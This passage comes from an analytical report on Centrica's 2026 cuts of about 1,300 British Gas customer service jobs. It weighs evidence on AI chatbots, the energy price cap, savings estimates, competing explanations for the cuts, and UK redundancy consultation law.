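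Workers with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained about 30%, while the most experienced and skilled got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The researchers think the tool learned from the best workers' conversations and passed their methods on to the others. If the whole gain came from shorter conversations, each issue would take about 13% less time. The tool used an early language model from around 2020, so a modern one might help more, but energy advisers handle different problems, often by phone.

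Fewer experiments have tested AI that deals with customers directly. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025), by Lu Fang, Zhe Yuan, Kaifu Zhang and colleagues, reports randomised trials at a large online retailer. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought had the biggest effect, raising sales by 16.3%. Some other uses of AI in the trials had no measurable effect on sales. The result shows that customers will act on a chatbot's answers, but answering a question about a product is much easier than correcting an account.

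Most figures on enquiries after the sale come from companies that make or sell the AI systems. CXM reported that OpenAI's Presence resolves 75% of calls to OpenAI's own support line without a person. An AI system from the software company ServiceNow closes 80–85% of requests to a service desk. Both companies have reason to choose flattering examples, and people who contact an AI company's support line may be unusually comfortable talking to a machine.

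The closest comparison to British Gas is AGL, an Australian energy supplier. Its virtual assistant handles 36% of chats without passing them to a person, or about 45,000 out of 125,000 a month, according to IBM's *AGL Energy is revolutionizing customer service with AI-powered self-service*. AGL introduced the assistant in early 2020, before today's language models, so a current AI agent could probably do considerably better.

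A chat normally counts as "contained" if it ended without reaching a person, whether or not the problem was solved. Suppose 100 customers dispute a bill and 60 of the chats end without a handover. If 10 of those 60 customers gave up and another 10 phoned the next day, containment is 60% but the AI agent solved at most 40 problems. To measure resolution, a supplier has to check whether the same customer gets in touch again about the same problem. For a disputed bill, that means waiting at least until the next bill arrives.

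## Costs, savings and the energy price cap

A supplier saves money when an app or an AI agent resolves an enquiry without an adviser, and under Britain's energy price cap it usually keeps the savings for years. The cap applies to default tariffs, which people are on if they haven't chosen a fixed deal. A supplier can't charge these customers more than the cap, so cutting costs is the surest way to earn more from them.

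A supplier cannot control most of its costs. A typical household paying by direct debit has a capped bill of £1,723 a year, of which wholesale energy makes up 47% and network charges 24%, according to Ofgem's *Energy price cap (default tariff) update from 1 October 2026* (2026). Operating, debt and industry costs, which include customer service, make up 17%, or about £293. Customer service is one of the few large costs that a supplier can cut by reorganising.

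### The transformation programme

In February 2026 Centrica set two targets for 2030: £500 million of underlying savings, and operating costs that stay flat in nominal terms, meaning without adjusting for inflation. The second target helps explain why the savings are called "underlying". If prices rise by 3% a year for five years, a company that spends £3.1 billion a year has to save about £500 million to keep its spending at that level. Centrica could therefore meet both targets without its nominal costs falling. The £3.1 billion figure is derived from the assumed inflation rate and may not be Centrica's actual cost base.

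Centrica invested £92 million in the programme in the first half of 2026. O'Brien put the comparable figure for a year earlier at perhaps £30 million or £40 million, according to Centrica's transcript. About £20 million of the £92 million was capital spending. The rest was operating spending, which O'Brien split roughly into thirds, with about £23 million each for redundancies and efficiencies, technology, and assorted projects. Centrica doesn't treat this spending as exceptional, so it lowers the reported profit. Earnings per share fell from 7.0p to 6.8p, but O'Shea told investors they would have grown by 8% without this spending.

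Operating costs excluding bad debt and depreciation fell by 3% from a year earlier, even with the programme's own spending included. The 1,300 job cuts cannot have contributed much, because Centrica announced the first 500 in June and the half-year ended on 30 June. Most of the fall must have come from earlier changes, and some of it may have come from selling businesses. When an analyst asked how much of the programme's total cost and benefit had come through so far, O'Shea said the programme was "still evolving", and neither he nor O'Brien gave a figure.

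### How the cap pays for customer service

By law Ofgem has to set one cap for all suppliers, though it can vary the level by region and payment method. It therefore can't look at what British Gas spends on advisers and allow that amount. Instead it estimates what an efficient "notional" supplier would spend. Ofgem's *Energy price cap operating cost and debt allowances decision* (2025), which appears to be the latest full review, did this in five steps:

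1. Ofgem collected suppliers' actual operating costs for 2023, including call centres, billing, IT and metering.
2. It took the average cost per customer, giving larger suppliers more weight.
3. It added £1.24 for the rise in employers' National Insurance in April 2025. It made no similar adjustment for the National Living Wage, because suppliers differ in how many of their staff earn it.
4. It divided the cost between payment methods and between gas and electricity, and then between the daily standing charge and the price per unit.
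5. It linked the core allowance to CPIH, a measure of consumer price inflation that includes homeowners' housing costs.

The table gives the results in pounds per year, in April 2025 prices, for a household that buys both gas and electricity. Standard credit customers pay after receiving a bill.

| Allowance | Direct debit | Standard credit | Prepayment | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core operating costs | 194 | 233 | 254 | 212 |
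| Debt | 58 | 166 | 20 | 74 |
| Smart meter adjustment | −4 | −4 | −18 | −6 |
| Industry charges | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 280 | 427 | 288 | 312 |

The first row includes advisers' wages. If a supplier that spends the average of £212 per customer cuts its cost to £206, it can still charge £212 for these costs under the cap, so it keeps £6 per customer.

The gap can also widen without further cuts, because the allowance rises with inflation whatever the supplier does. At 3% inflation, an allowance of £212 would rise to about £239 after four years. A supplier that held its costs at £212 would by then be keeping an extra £27 a year per customer, which makes flat nominal costs an attractive target for a company with capped prices. Across British Gas's 7.45 million households, £27 would come to about £200 million a year. This is an upper limit, because some of those households have fixed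 deals and Centrica's target covers the whole group, not just energy supply.

### When customers get the saving

Households on the cap benefit when Ofgem collects new cost data and resets the allowance. The first allowance used costs from 2017 and applied from January 2019 to the end of June 2025. Suppliers had become more efficient by then, and the reset took an average of £8 a year off the cap.

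Customers didn't get the full benefit of the improvement, because Ofgem relaxed its benchmark at the same time. The old allowance was set £5 below the costs of the lower-quartile supplier, which was cheaper than about three quarters of the others, while the new one is based on the average. Ofgem reasoned that a supplier may have high costs because its customers need more help, and that households end up paying when a supplier fails. It also judged that suppliers had already made the biggest savings, though it named AI as a possible source of more.

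Some respondents asked for regular reviews. Ofgem refused, partly because suppliers "would have less time to benefit from efficiency improvements". If the current allowance lasts as long as the first one did, a supplier will keep a saving made in 2026 until about the start of 2032. Ofgem can still step in earlier if costs diverge from the allowance "materially and systematically", which would presumably include AI making customer service much cheaper at every supplier.

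Even when the allowance is reset, customers get only part of one supplier's saving. If a supplier with a share *s* of the customers cuts its cost per customer by *d*, the weighted average falls by only *s* × *d*. A supplier with a quarter of the market that saves £6 per customer lowers the allowance by £1.50 and keeps the other £4.50. If every supplier saves £6, the allowance falls by £6, so British Gas's customers get the full saving only if its rivals cut costs too.

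The changes to the cap since 2025 have not passed on any savings from customer service. Operating, debt and industry costs rose by £9 in January 2026, from £270 to £279, because of what Ofgem's *Summary of changes to energy price cap 1 January to 31 March* (2025) calls the Benchmark Review. This was probably the review of household energy consumption that Ofgem had promised in May. Suppliers don't recover their fixed costs if households use less energy than the cap assumes. The October 2026 update only put new inputs into the existing formulas. In January 2027 the cap will rise by £443 to £2,166, and The News International's *UK energy bills to rise 26% to £2,166 from January 2027* (2026) attributes the rise to wholesale gas prices.

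Customers on fixed deals could benefit sooner if British Gas used its savings to undercut other suppliers, but there is little sign of that so far. Centrica reports that its average fixed price margin per UK energy customer rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, while retail customer numbers fell slightly. O'Brien described the approach as "value over volume". He also told investors that margins in household supply had been broadly in line with the price cap since it began, so any efficiency gains seem to have gone towards other costs.

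### What the job cuts might save

O'Brien did not tell investors how much the 1,300 job cuts would save. If each job costs £35,000 a year, including employer's National Insurance and pension contributions, the cuts would save £45.5 million a year. That is about 9% of the £500 million target, or about £6 per household customer.

The estimate is probably too high, because some of the jobs are with contractors abroad, where wages are usually lower. With *x* offshore roles costing *c* each,

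annual saving = 1,300 × £35,000 − *x* × (£35,000 − *c*)

Centrica has not published *x*, which could be any number up to about 800. In the table, each offshore role is assumed to cost British Gas £12,000 a year.

| Offshore roles among the 1,300 | Annual saving | Share of the £500 million | Per household customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £45.5 million | 9.1% | £6.11 |
| 400 | £36.3 million | 7.3% | £4.87 |
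| 800 | £27.1 million | 5.4% | £3.64 |

The saving would be larger if many of the support staff are accountants or IT specialists earning more than £35,000. But Centrica also has to pay for redundancies and for whatever software takes over some of the work. It spent £23 million on redundancies and efficiencies in the first half of 2026. If all of that was for these jobs, it would use up half of the first year's saving in the top row. On any of these assumptions, Centrica has to find more than 90% of the £500 million elsewhere.

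A household would hardly notice £6, which is less than 0.4% of the current capped bill. January's price rise is more than 70 times as large. The amount is significant for the supplier, because the cap allows a profit before interest and tax of only 2.7% of the bill, or about £47. An extra £6 would increase that profit by about an eighth.

### The other pressures on Centrica's results

Centrica's group EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, fell from £900 million in the first half of 2025 to £737 million a year later. Analysts had expected £775 million, and the shares fell 3.3% on the morning of the results, AJ Bell reported. The infrastructure division accounted for £150 million of the £163 million drop, and customer service had little to do with it. More than £100 million of the division's decline came from the disposal of assets at Spirit Energy, Centrica's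 oil and gas producer, and most of the rest from production outages and lower prices for nuclear power. Retail EBITDA rose from £338 million to £346 million, though Centrica expects the division to finish the year towards the lower end of its £500–800 million range.

For the retail business, unpaid bills are a bigger problem than the cost of advisers. The half-year bad debt charge for UK energy supply rose by £57 million, more than the 1,300 job cuts would save in a full year, even on the highest estimate above. At the end of June, customers owed the business about £2 billion after deducting Centrica's provisions for bad debt.

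The cap covers bad debt much as it covers the cost of advisers. Ofgem allows suppliers the average cost of unpaid bills, so a supplier that is worse than its rivals at collecting money bears the difference. O'Shea told investors that Centrica used to lead the industry on bad debt and was now average at best. Its share of the industry's bad debts rose from 23% to 34% when other suppliers resumed fitting prepayment meters without customers' consent. O'Shea doubted that this was a coincidence and would not rule out British Gas doing the same.

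Part of the debt allowance also rises automatically with the bill. It averages 3.6% of bills, so the £443 increase in January could raise what suppliers may charge for other people's debts by up to £16 a year. That is more than twice the saving from the job cuts.

Centrica raised its interim dividend by 9%, from 1.83p to 2.0p per share. It is paying out 29% of adjusted earnings per share, compared with 26% a year earlier. The company has between 4.5 and 5 billion shares, so the increase costs roughly £8 million and the whole interim dividend £90–100 million. Centrica invested far more, £698 million in six months, including £367 million for the Severn gas-fired power station. Net cash fell from £2.5 billion to £709 million within a year. O'Shea did not expect Centrica to buy back more shares soon, because he thought investment would create more value.

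### Critics of the profits and Centrica's reply

Campaigners focused instead on the £497 million of adjusted operating profit in the same results. This took the total profit made by British Gas and its successor company since privatisation 40 years ago to more than £56 billion, according to End Fuel Poverty Coalition analysis reported in Morning Star's *British Gas owners rake in over £56bn since privatisation 40 years ago*. Simon Francis, the coalition's co-ordinator, argued that Centrica had made its recent profits "on the backs of households struggling in energy debt" and called for more public control. The coalition estimates that about 5.5 million households spend more than a fifth of their income on energy.

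The £56 billion overstates what Centrica has earned from household bills, because the company also makes money from gas production, trading and nuclear power. In the first half of 2026 retail brought in a little under half of group EBITDA, and that includes business customers and boiler repairs. Francis's claim about debt is better supported. O'Brien told investors that he expected the cost of bad debt to be "socialised and recovered over time", which means customers who pay their bills will cover much of it. Ofgem defends this by arguing that more suppliers would otherwise go bust, which would probably cost customers more.

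O'Shea argues that Centrica needs to be efficient because it can't sell more to its customers unless it serves them cheaply and well. He told investors that the company could have fewer roles, lower costs and "record customer satisfaction" at the same time. The satisfaction scores don't show whether that will last, because Centrica collected them before most of the 1,300 people had left.

O'Shea is closer to the campaigners on affordability than he might seem from the argument over profits. He wants a social tariff, with the government using tax and benefit records to work out who can't afford their energy. In the extreme case, those households would pay nothing and better-off ones would pay more. Suppliers would then stop billing and chasing people who can't pay, which would save some of the staff time spent collecting debts.

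## Whether AI is the cause of the cuts

Centrica and the GMB disagree about why customer service jobs are going, and both could be partly right. If people stop ringing because a chatbot answers their billing questions, O'Shea can truthfully call that a change in customer behaviour, even though the chatbot is doing work that advisers used to do. A more useful question is how many of the 1,300 jobs Centrica would have cut without AI.

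### What Centrica and the GMB said

CXM wrote in its main report that Centrica insisted AI had nothing to do with the first 500 cuts when it announced them in June, but did not quote the denial. In a shorter item, CXM wrote only that Centrica had "pointed to changing customer behaviour", which is a weaker claim because it does not rule out AI as another reason.

An outright denial would also have been hard to reconcile with Centrica's annual report for 2025, in which O'Shea listed reduced call volumes among the results of using technology and AI. If AI helped to reduce calls, and fewer calls mean fewer jobs, then AI played some part in the cuts, though perhaps a very small one.

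In its half-year report in July, Centrica said AI tools supported its work on the causes of customer contact. CXM treated this as a new explanation for the extra 800 job cuts, separate from the one for the first 500. But the passage AGCC quoted describes the aims of the whole transformation programme and doesn't mention any group of jobs. In the results release, just above the line about the job cuts, Centrica credited "Transformation programme and changing customer behaviour" with making its operations more efficient.

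O'Shea was more definite with reporters that day. "AI isn't driving these particular job reductions", he said, according to Job and Chourasia, and he attributed them mainly to changing customer behaviour. His statement doesn't rule out AI as a cause of later cuts, or other causes for these. Customer behaviour also can't explain all 1,300 job cuts, because STV News reported that Centrica was cutting support functions to make them more efficient, and customers using the app instead of phoning doesn't reduce the need for support staff such as accountants.

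O'Shea was more enthusiastic about AI when he spoke to investors. He told them that the company had "an opportunity to harness AI to become much more efficient", according to Centrica's transcript, but he didn't connect this with the 1,300 jobs. He attributed the smaller workforce to self-service and lower customer contact, much as he did when speaking to reporters.

CXM printed the fullest quotation from Charlotte Brumpton-Childs, the GMB's national secretary, who accused British Gas of "slashing hundreds of human jobs and giving them to chatbots". CXM says the union blames chatbots for all 1,300 cuts, but "hundreds" would fit the 500 or so contact staff better. Eastern Eye instead reports a claim that investment in AI will ultimately replace hundreds of customer service jobs. That claim is easier to defend, because Brumpton-Childs gave no figures for the enquiries that Cosmo, British Gas's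 chatbot, already resolves without staff.

Brumpton-Childs also called the staff "massively overworked". If they are, O'Shea has to explain why a 20% fall in contact, which should have lightened advisers' workload, has not done so. Centrica may already have left posts empty, or the remaining calls may be harder. Figures on how much of each shift advisers spend with customers would help to settle this, but neither side has published any.

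### What the 90% figure shows

O'Shea supported his explanation by saying that over 90% of customers "actually use digital channels in the first instance", as CXM quotes him. AGCC quotes the figure as "about 90%". Other journalists made the claim stronger. STV News wrote that around 90% "opt" for digital support, which presents this as a choice. A picture caption in IBTimes UK's *British Gas Owner's AI Drive Leaves 1,300 Call Centre Workers Without Jobs* (2026) describes 90% of customers as "now preferring online contact". The caption also says that AI is not the cause, although the headline directly above it attributes the job losses to AI.

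The strongest version appeared on the technology site Digital Trends. In *Humans actually prefer talking to an AI than a support person*, Mangalam (2026) attributed the view in the headline to a "gas giant". In a milder summary, Mangalam writes that O'Shea argued people are moving toward digital channels and AI tools. In the remarks that CXM, AGCC and Job and Chourasia quote, O'Shea never uses the word "prefer" or compares AI with a human adviser. The headline looks like a loose paraphrase of the 90% figure.

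The figure doesn't show that customers use AI. Suppose 92 out of 100 customers start online, and 70 of them open the app, 14 read a help page and 8 start a chat. At most 8 have then talked to an AI, and some of those will have reached a human adviser.

Customers' use of the app doesn't show that they prefer it. They may open it because the phone lines are closed, they expect a queue, or the website makes the phone number hard to find. British Gas could test their preference by offering callers a choice between an AI agent and an adviser, both available immediately and able to change the account. It would also have to ask them afterwards whether they would make the same choice again.

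There is little independent British evidence on what customers prefer. According to Martin-Smith (2026), in *Ofcom AI Report 2026*, the communications regulator Ofcom reported in September 2026 that one in 12 people now use AI for telecoms. This figure again measures use rather than preference, and it may include people who ask a general chatbot to find them a broadband deal.

International surveys contradict the headline. McGill University's *Despite rise of chatbots, people still prefer human customer services* (2025) cites research by the consultancy PwC which found that more than two-thirds of people would rather speak to a human agent. When the research firm Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. But many of these people had probably used only scripted chatbots, which often misunderstand the question,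 and might think better of a current AI agent.

The best evidence in AI's favour comes from Octopus Energy, a rival of British Gas. Its chief executive, Greg Jackson, wrote in May 2023 that emails answered by AI had an 80% satisfaction rate, compared with 65% for those answered by staff, according to City AM's *AI doing the work of over 200 people at Octopus*. These are the company's own figures, and the comparison is fair only if the AI and the staff answered similar emails. Suppose 80% of customers with simple questions and 50% of those with hard ones are satisfied, whoever replies. If the AI answers only simple questions and staff answer equal numbers of both kinds, the AI scores 80% and the staff 65%, even though they are equally good.

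The surveys and O'Shea's figure can both be accurate, since the same customer may want to send a meter reading through the app but talk to a person when her bill is wrong.

### Six possible causes

At least six things could have led to the cuts, and more than one of them probably did.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| AI resolving enquiries | Counts of enquiries that AI finished alone, with no repeat contact |
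| Ordinary self-service | More use of the app for tasks that customers used to phone about |
| Fewer billing errors | Fewer corrected bills and fewer calls about them |
| Fewer customers | Customer numbers falling about as fast as staff numbers |
| A cost target | A savings figure that Centrica set before it forecast customer contact |
| Expected gains from AI | Staffing plans that rely on software not yet in use |

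The loss of customers explains almost none of the 1,300 job cuts. British Gas lost about 0.7% of its households in the first half of 2026, and cutting its 3,600 customer operations jobs by the same proportion would remove about 25.

Fewer billing errors probably explain more of the cuts than AI does. Half of British Gas customers told the consumer group Which? that they had at least one customer service problem when they contacted the company in the year to May 2024. Complaints then fell by two per 100 household energy customers during 2025.

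CallMiner gives a figure of 20 million contacts, apparently per year. That is about 270 per 100 household customers, so a 20% fall removes 54. If each avoided complaint saved five contacts, the two avoided complaints per 100 customers would account for 10 of the 54. The true number could be higher, because many people who ring about an odd bill never make a complaint, and the periods don't match exactly. Still, preventing errors would have to save far more contacts than this to explain most of the fall.

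Ordinary self-service is a better-supported explanation for the cuts. It was the first reason O'Shea gave investors for needing fewer people, but without a figure for the previous year, it isn't clear which calls the app has replaced.

It is harder to judge how many enquiries AI resolves, partly because Centrica hasn't explained what it counts as a contact. If chats with Cosmo count, the enquiries it resolved are still in the total and can't explain the 20% fall. If those chats don't count, the enquiries could explain some of the fall without anyone outside the company knowing.

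A fifth of 20 million contacts is four million a year. The assistant at AGL, the Australian supplier, finishes about 540,000 chats a year without passing them to a person. To account for all four million, Cosmo would need to have added more than seven times as many in a single year as AGL's assistant finishes. The comparison is loose because AGL is smaller and its assistant dates from 2020.

AI could also reduce jobs without talking to customers, by writing up calls or doing paperwork in the support functions. O'Shea told investors about something similar in Centrica's trading arm, where an in-house software platform automates back-office tasks. He called this a "massive, massive efficiency gain", but did not describe the platform as AI or connect it with the 1,300 jobs.

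The evidence that a cost target drove the cuts is more direct. Centrica set its £500 million savings target in February 2026, four months before it announced any of these cuts, and O'Brien presented the 1,300 role reductions to investors as part of the programme to meet it. AJ Bell reported that O'Shea spoke of "efficiency through the organisation" in the results. ПРАЙМ reported that Sky News gave cost-cutting as the reason for November's customer service cuts too.

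A cost target is consistent with O'Shea's explanation. When customers call less, a company can keep the same staff and answer faster, give each caller more time, or cut jobs. Fewer calls make job cuts possible, and a savings target makes a company more likely to choose them. The target also explains the cuts to support functions, which customer behaviour does not.

Centrica may be cutting some jobs because it expects AI to do the work later. O'Brien told investors that the benefits of technology spending would take a couple of years to come through, and Centrica plans to make the cuts over two years. Some of the people leaving in 2027 or 2028 may therefore be doing work that the company expects software to take over by then. But O'Brien listed the 1,300 role reductions among the changes with "more immediate" benefits. Only Centrica's staffing plans would show how much it is relying on future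 software.

Of the six, the cost target and ordinary self-service have the most evidence. The case that AI already does the work of most of these people is weak, but Centrica could do a lot to settle this by publishing how many enquiries Cosmo completes.

### The Oldbury call centre

Centrica was attributing call centre cuts to customers moving online long before today's AI. In April 2016 British Gas announced that it would close its call centre in Oldbury, in the West Midlands, cutting 684 jobs. The company said it could close the site because more customers preferred to make contact online, according to Eurofound's *Centrica, Internal restructuring in United Kingdom* (2015), a factsheet later updated to cover the closure. Three other call centres were expected to stay open. ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022, so these jobs were not lost to modern AI agents.

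The closure was part of a plan Centrica announced in July 2015 to cut 6,000 jobs and create 2,000 others, a net loss of more than a tenth of its British workforce. The GMB welcomed the new posts and was optimistic about customer-facing jobs. Nine months later, British Gas announced the Oldbury closure.

The Oldbury closure shows that a move online can be enough for British Gas to close a large call centre, even without language models. This makes O'Shea's explanation for the 2026 cuts more believable but doesn't prove it. The split of work between the app and the chatbot may have changed since then, and the company could be repeating an earlier explanation for cuts that have a different cause.

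It also doesn't show that online contact was the real reason in 2016. Centrica had chosen the number 6,000 long before it named Oldbury. In 2016 it also cut 500 jobs under the same plan, mainly in loft and cavity wall insulation, and a British Gas executive spoke of meeting "the changing needs of our customers", Energy Voice reported. Online contact can't replace insulation work, so Centrica evidently used this kind of language for cuts that had nothing to do with call centres.

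Other rounds of cuts came with other explanations:

| When | Jobs to go | Circumstances or reasons reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2000s | 800 in the back office | Streamlining, with a new £430 million billing system |
| 2015–16 | 6,000, including 684 at Oldbury | Competition, efficiency and customers moving online |
| 2017 | About 1,500 | A £250 million savings aim and 261,000 lost customers |
| 2019 | About 700 in management and the back office | Fierce competition, departing customers and the price cap |
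| 2026 | About 1,300 | Mainly changing customer behaviour |

Personnel Today's *HR jobs at risk as British Gas prepares to axe 800 more* gives the details in the first row, and The Week's *British Gas owner to axe 1,500 jobs* (2017) gives those for 2017. ITV News' *British Gas owner Centrica planning 700 management and back office job cuts* (2019) quotes a statement in which a spokesman gave the reasons for the 2019 cuts and called them part of an "ongoing transformation".

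Centrica has cut jobs both when it was losing customers and when its customer numbers were nearly steady, and both before and after language models arrived. It was cutting costs in all of these rounds, which suggests that it might well have cut some jobs in 2026 even without AI. This pattern can't show how many, since better software may have let the company cut more jobs or cut them sooner.

### Why companies overstate or understate AI's part

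Executives announcing layoffs have some choice about which cause to emphasise. Investors will usually be happier to hear that new software has made staff unnecessary than that the company hired too many people or that sales are weak. In January 2026, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics suspected that some companies were dressing up layoffs as good news in this way.

Companies also have good reasons to play AI down. Staff who expect a chatbot to replace them may leave early or refuse to help train it, and customers who dislike chatbots may switch supplier. Centrica has more to lose than most companies here, since it sells an essential service, has a poor score for handling complaints, and wants help from Ofgem and ministers on unpaid bills and gas storage. The GMB, however, has an interest in emphasising AI, because it is easier to campaign against chatbots taking jobs than against customers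 using an app.

Both pressures can affect the same company, as they did at Amazon. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that generative AI would shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October, and Jassy then told investors that the cuts were about company culture and not really driven by AI, at least for now. Like O'Shea, he denied that AI was behind the announced cuts but did not rule it out as a cause of future ones.

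This problem also affects counts of AI layoffs. The American outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tallies the reasons employers give, recorded 1.2 million job cuts in 2025, of which about 55,000, or less than 5%, were attributed to AI. If the tally included Centrica, none of the 1,300 cuts would count as AI cuts under O'Shea's explanation, but hundreds would under Brumpton-Childs's. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers to tick a box on their layoff notices if automation was a cause, and no employer ticked it in the first few months.

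Executives have less reason to distort their answers in a confidential survey. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed service companies in its region in 2025. Only 1% said they had laid people off because of AI in the previous six months, but 13% expected to in the next six. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, covers almost 6,000 executives in Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of the firms reported that AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the firms surveyed expected it to reduce their employment by 0.7% over the next three.

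Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed about 1,000 executives around the world in December 2025 and got a very different result. In *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (2026), they report that some 60% had already reduced headcount in anticipation of what AI would do, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI already in use. The 60% figure is too far from those in the other surveys for them all to have covered the same kind of firm. Davenport and Srinivasan probably reached more large companies with ambitious AI plans, a description that fits Centrica better than it fits a typical small employer.

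All three surveys found more executives expecting AI to reduce jobs than reporting that it had already done so. This makes it more plausible that Centrica's plans for 2027 and 2028 allow for AI that isn't yet doing the work. But the surveys ended before most of 2026's improvements in AI, so the share of companies cutting jobs because of AI already in use may have been higher by July.

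## How consultation, redundancy and outsourcing work in these cuts

Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, an adviser is redundant if her employer needs fewer people to do her kind of work, whether the cause is a chatbot, an app or a savings target. The dispute between O'Shea and the GMB over AI therefore doesn't affect an adviser's redundancy pay or Centrica's duty to consult. It could still matter in the talks, because an employer has to give staff representatives its reasons for the cuts.

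### Five ways to remove a job

| Route | What happens to the worker | Counts towards collective consultation? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled vacancy | She leaves by choice and nobody replaces her | No |
| Redeployment | She moves to another job in the company | Sometimes |
| Voluntary redundancy | She agrees to go in return for a payment | Usually |
| Compulsory redundancy | The employer selects and dismisses her | Yes |
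| Smaller outsourcing contract | The contractor moves or dismisses her | Not for British Gas |

Centrica plans to cut jobs both by leaving vacancies unfilled and by making redundancies, but the proportions are unknown. Neither CXM nor Eastern Eye reported whether it would ask for volunteers first. When Centrica planned 6,000 cuts in 2015, it expected about half to come through redundancy, according to Eurofound. If the same share applied to the 500 or so contact jobs, there would be about 250 redundancies.

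In theory, Centrica could cut all 500 jobs without dismissing anybody. If customer operations employs 3,600 people and 10% leave each year, about 700 will have left in two years. The 10% is an assumption, and many call centres lose staff faster. But resignations don't always come from the sites or teams with too many people, and waiting for them delays the savings.

Redeployment depends on what other jobs the company has. An adviser who accepts a different job instead of redundancy gets at least four weeks to try it. If the job is suitable and she unreasonably refuses it, she loses her redundancy pay. An engineering apprenticeship at Centrica would hardly be a suitable alternative for most advisers, since the work, the pay and perhaps the location would be different.

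Unfilled vacancies and smaller contracts need no collective consultation. That may be how Centrica had already completed some of the cuts by July.

### Collective consultation, step by step

An employer in Great Britain must consult collectively when it proposes to make at least 20 employees redundant at one establishment within 90 days. The process runs as follows:

1. The employer counts the redundancies it proposes at each establishment. For 20 to 99, it must begin consulting at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect. For 100 or more, the minimum is 45 days.
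2. It gives the representatives its reasons in writing, with the number and kinds of jobs affected, how many such staff work at the site, how it will select people, the timetable and how it will calculate any payment above the legal minimum. It must also describe its use of agency workers. If it recognises a union for these staff, it has to deal with that union.
3. It notifies the government on a form called HR1, at least 30 or 45 days before the first dismissal, and copies the form to the representatives. Failure to notify is a criminal offence.
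4. The two sides discuss how to avoid dismissals, reduce their number and soften their effects. The employer must do this "with a view to reaching agreement", but it doesn't have to reach one.
5. It gives notice to individuals only after the collective talks have finished. It should also have talked to each of them about selection and other jobs.

Union representatives learned more about Royal Mail's job cuts than the public did. The company announced up to 2,500 job losses, mostly among managers, and told staff that frontline colleagues would not be affected. But CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Royal Mail Announcement* (2026) says the company notified the Communication Workers Union that about 183 jobs in grades the union represents were in scope. The union met the company on 8 October and then received the formal consultation documents. The equivalent documents from Centrica would show how many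 of its own support staff are at risk, which would help break down the 800 jobs for which it has not published details.

Representatives cannot veto a redundancy, but they can challenge the selection criteria and propose retraining, a slower timetable or a search for volunteers at other sites. If Centrica argues that fewer calls mean fewer advisers, they can ask for call volumes and handling times. But an employment tribunal will rarely question the business case for cutting jobs. The duty to consult also starts only once the employer has a proposal. By then the savings may already be in its budget, and Centrica's savings target did come before the cuts.

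### Why the number at each site matters

After the retailers Woolworths and Ethel Austin collapsed, about 4,400 workers got no compensation for the lack of consultation because their shops had fewer than 20 staff. The European Court of Justice accepted in 2015 that each shop could be a separate "establishment".

If Centrica divided 500 redundancies equally between the six sites that CXM and Eastern Eye named, each would lose about 83 people and the minimum consultation period would be 30 days. At a site losing 100, it would be 45 days. Small support teams in other offices might lose fewer than 20 people and get no collective consultation.

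Redundancies also count together only if they fall within the same 90 days. Centrica's two-year plan spans about eight such periods, so 500 redundancies spread evenly over that time and six sites would be about 10 per site in each period, below the threshold of 20. Cuts usually come in batches, so some sites will probably pass 20. But the count can exclude people the employer is already consulting about, so a later round may have to reach 20 on its own.

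The Employment Rights Act 2025 adds a second test, which will count redundancies across the whole organisation. In *Implementing the Employment Rights Act* (2026), a statement to the UK Parliament, ministers promised a "phased approach" to consulting on the Act's reforms. The new test is not due until 2027, and until then only the one-establishment rule applies. The new test will help staff spread across many small sites, though perhaps not in a slow programme like Centrica's. Even if all 1,300 people were Centrica employees and all were made redundant, spreading the cuts evenly over the programme would mean only about 160 redundancies in 90 days, which would fall below a threshold such as 250.

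### The penalty for not consulting

If an employer fails to consult properly, a tribunal can order it to pay each affected employee a "protective award". The Act raised the maximum award from 90 to 180 days' pay on 6 April 2026, before Centrica announced its cuts. Tribunals usually start from the maximum when an employer has not consulted at all, and reduce it if there are mitigating circumstances.

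For an adviser on £29,000 a year, 180 days' pay is about £14,300. Failing to consult 83 such advisers at one site could cost £1.2 million, and failing to consult 500 could cost £7.2 million.

The increase is meant to stop employers from treating the penalty as a business expense. In 2022 P&O Ferries dismissed nearly 800 seafarers without consulting their unions, and its chief executive told MPs that the company had knowingly broken the law. The higher penalty may still not deter everyone. If each job costs £35,000 a year, as assumed earlier, cutting 500 jobs would save enough to cover a £7.2 million penalty in less than five months. There is no evidence that Centrica has failed to consult, and because it depends on Ofgem and ministers, it would have more to lose than the penalty.

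### What an adviser with ten years' service would get

Statutory redundancy pay depends on age, length of service and weekly pay:

redundancy pay = weekly pay × number of weeks

Statutory redundancy pay is a week and a half's pay for each full year of service from the age of 41, one week's pay for each year between 22 and 40, and half a week's pay for each earlier year. The calculation caps weekly pay at £751 and service at 20 years. Employees with less than two years' service do not qualify.

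Full-time pay for two grades of British Gas customer staff rose to £29,000 a year in April 2025, according to GMB's *British Gas* (2025), a page of bulletins for members. That is £557.69 a week, well below the £751 limit.

| Age at redundancy | Weeks of pay for ten years' service | Statutory payment |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | £5,577 |
| 45 | 12 | £6,692 |
| 55 | 15 | £8,365 |

A pay rise since then would increase these amounts in proportion, so a 4% rise would give the 35-year-old £5,800. She is also entitled to ten weeks' notice, or pay instead. Redundancy pay is normally tax-free up to £30,000, while pay for the notice period is taxable.

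Employers can pay more than the minimum, and Centrica may well do so. The £23 million or so it spent on redundancies and efficiencies in the first half of 2026 would cover payments of £5,577 each to more than 4,000 advisers, far more than the whole plan involves. Either the payments were well above the minimum, or much of the money went on something else.

From 1 January 2027, employees can claim unfair dismissal after six months' service instead of two years, which will give newer staff somewhat better protection for the rest of the programme. They could then challenge an unfair selection process, but would still get no statutory redundancy pay.

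### Workers employed by contractors abroad

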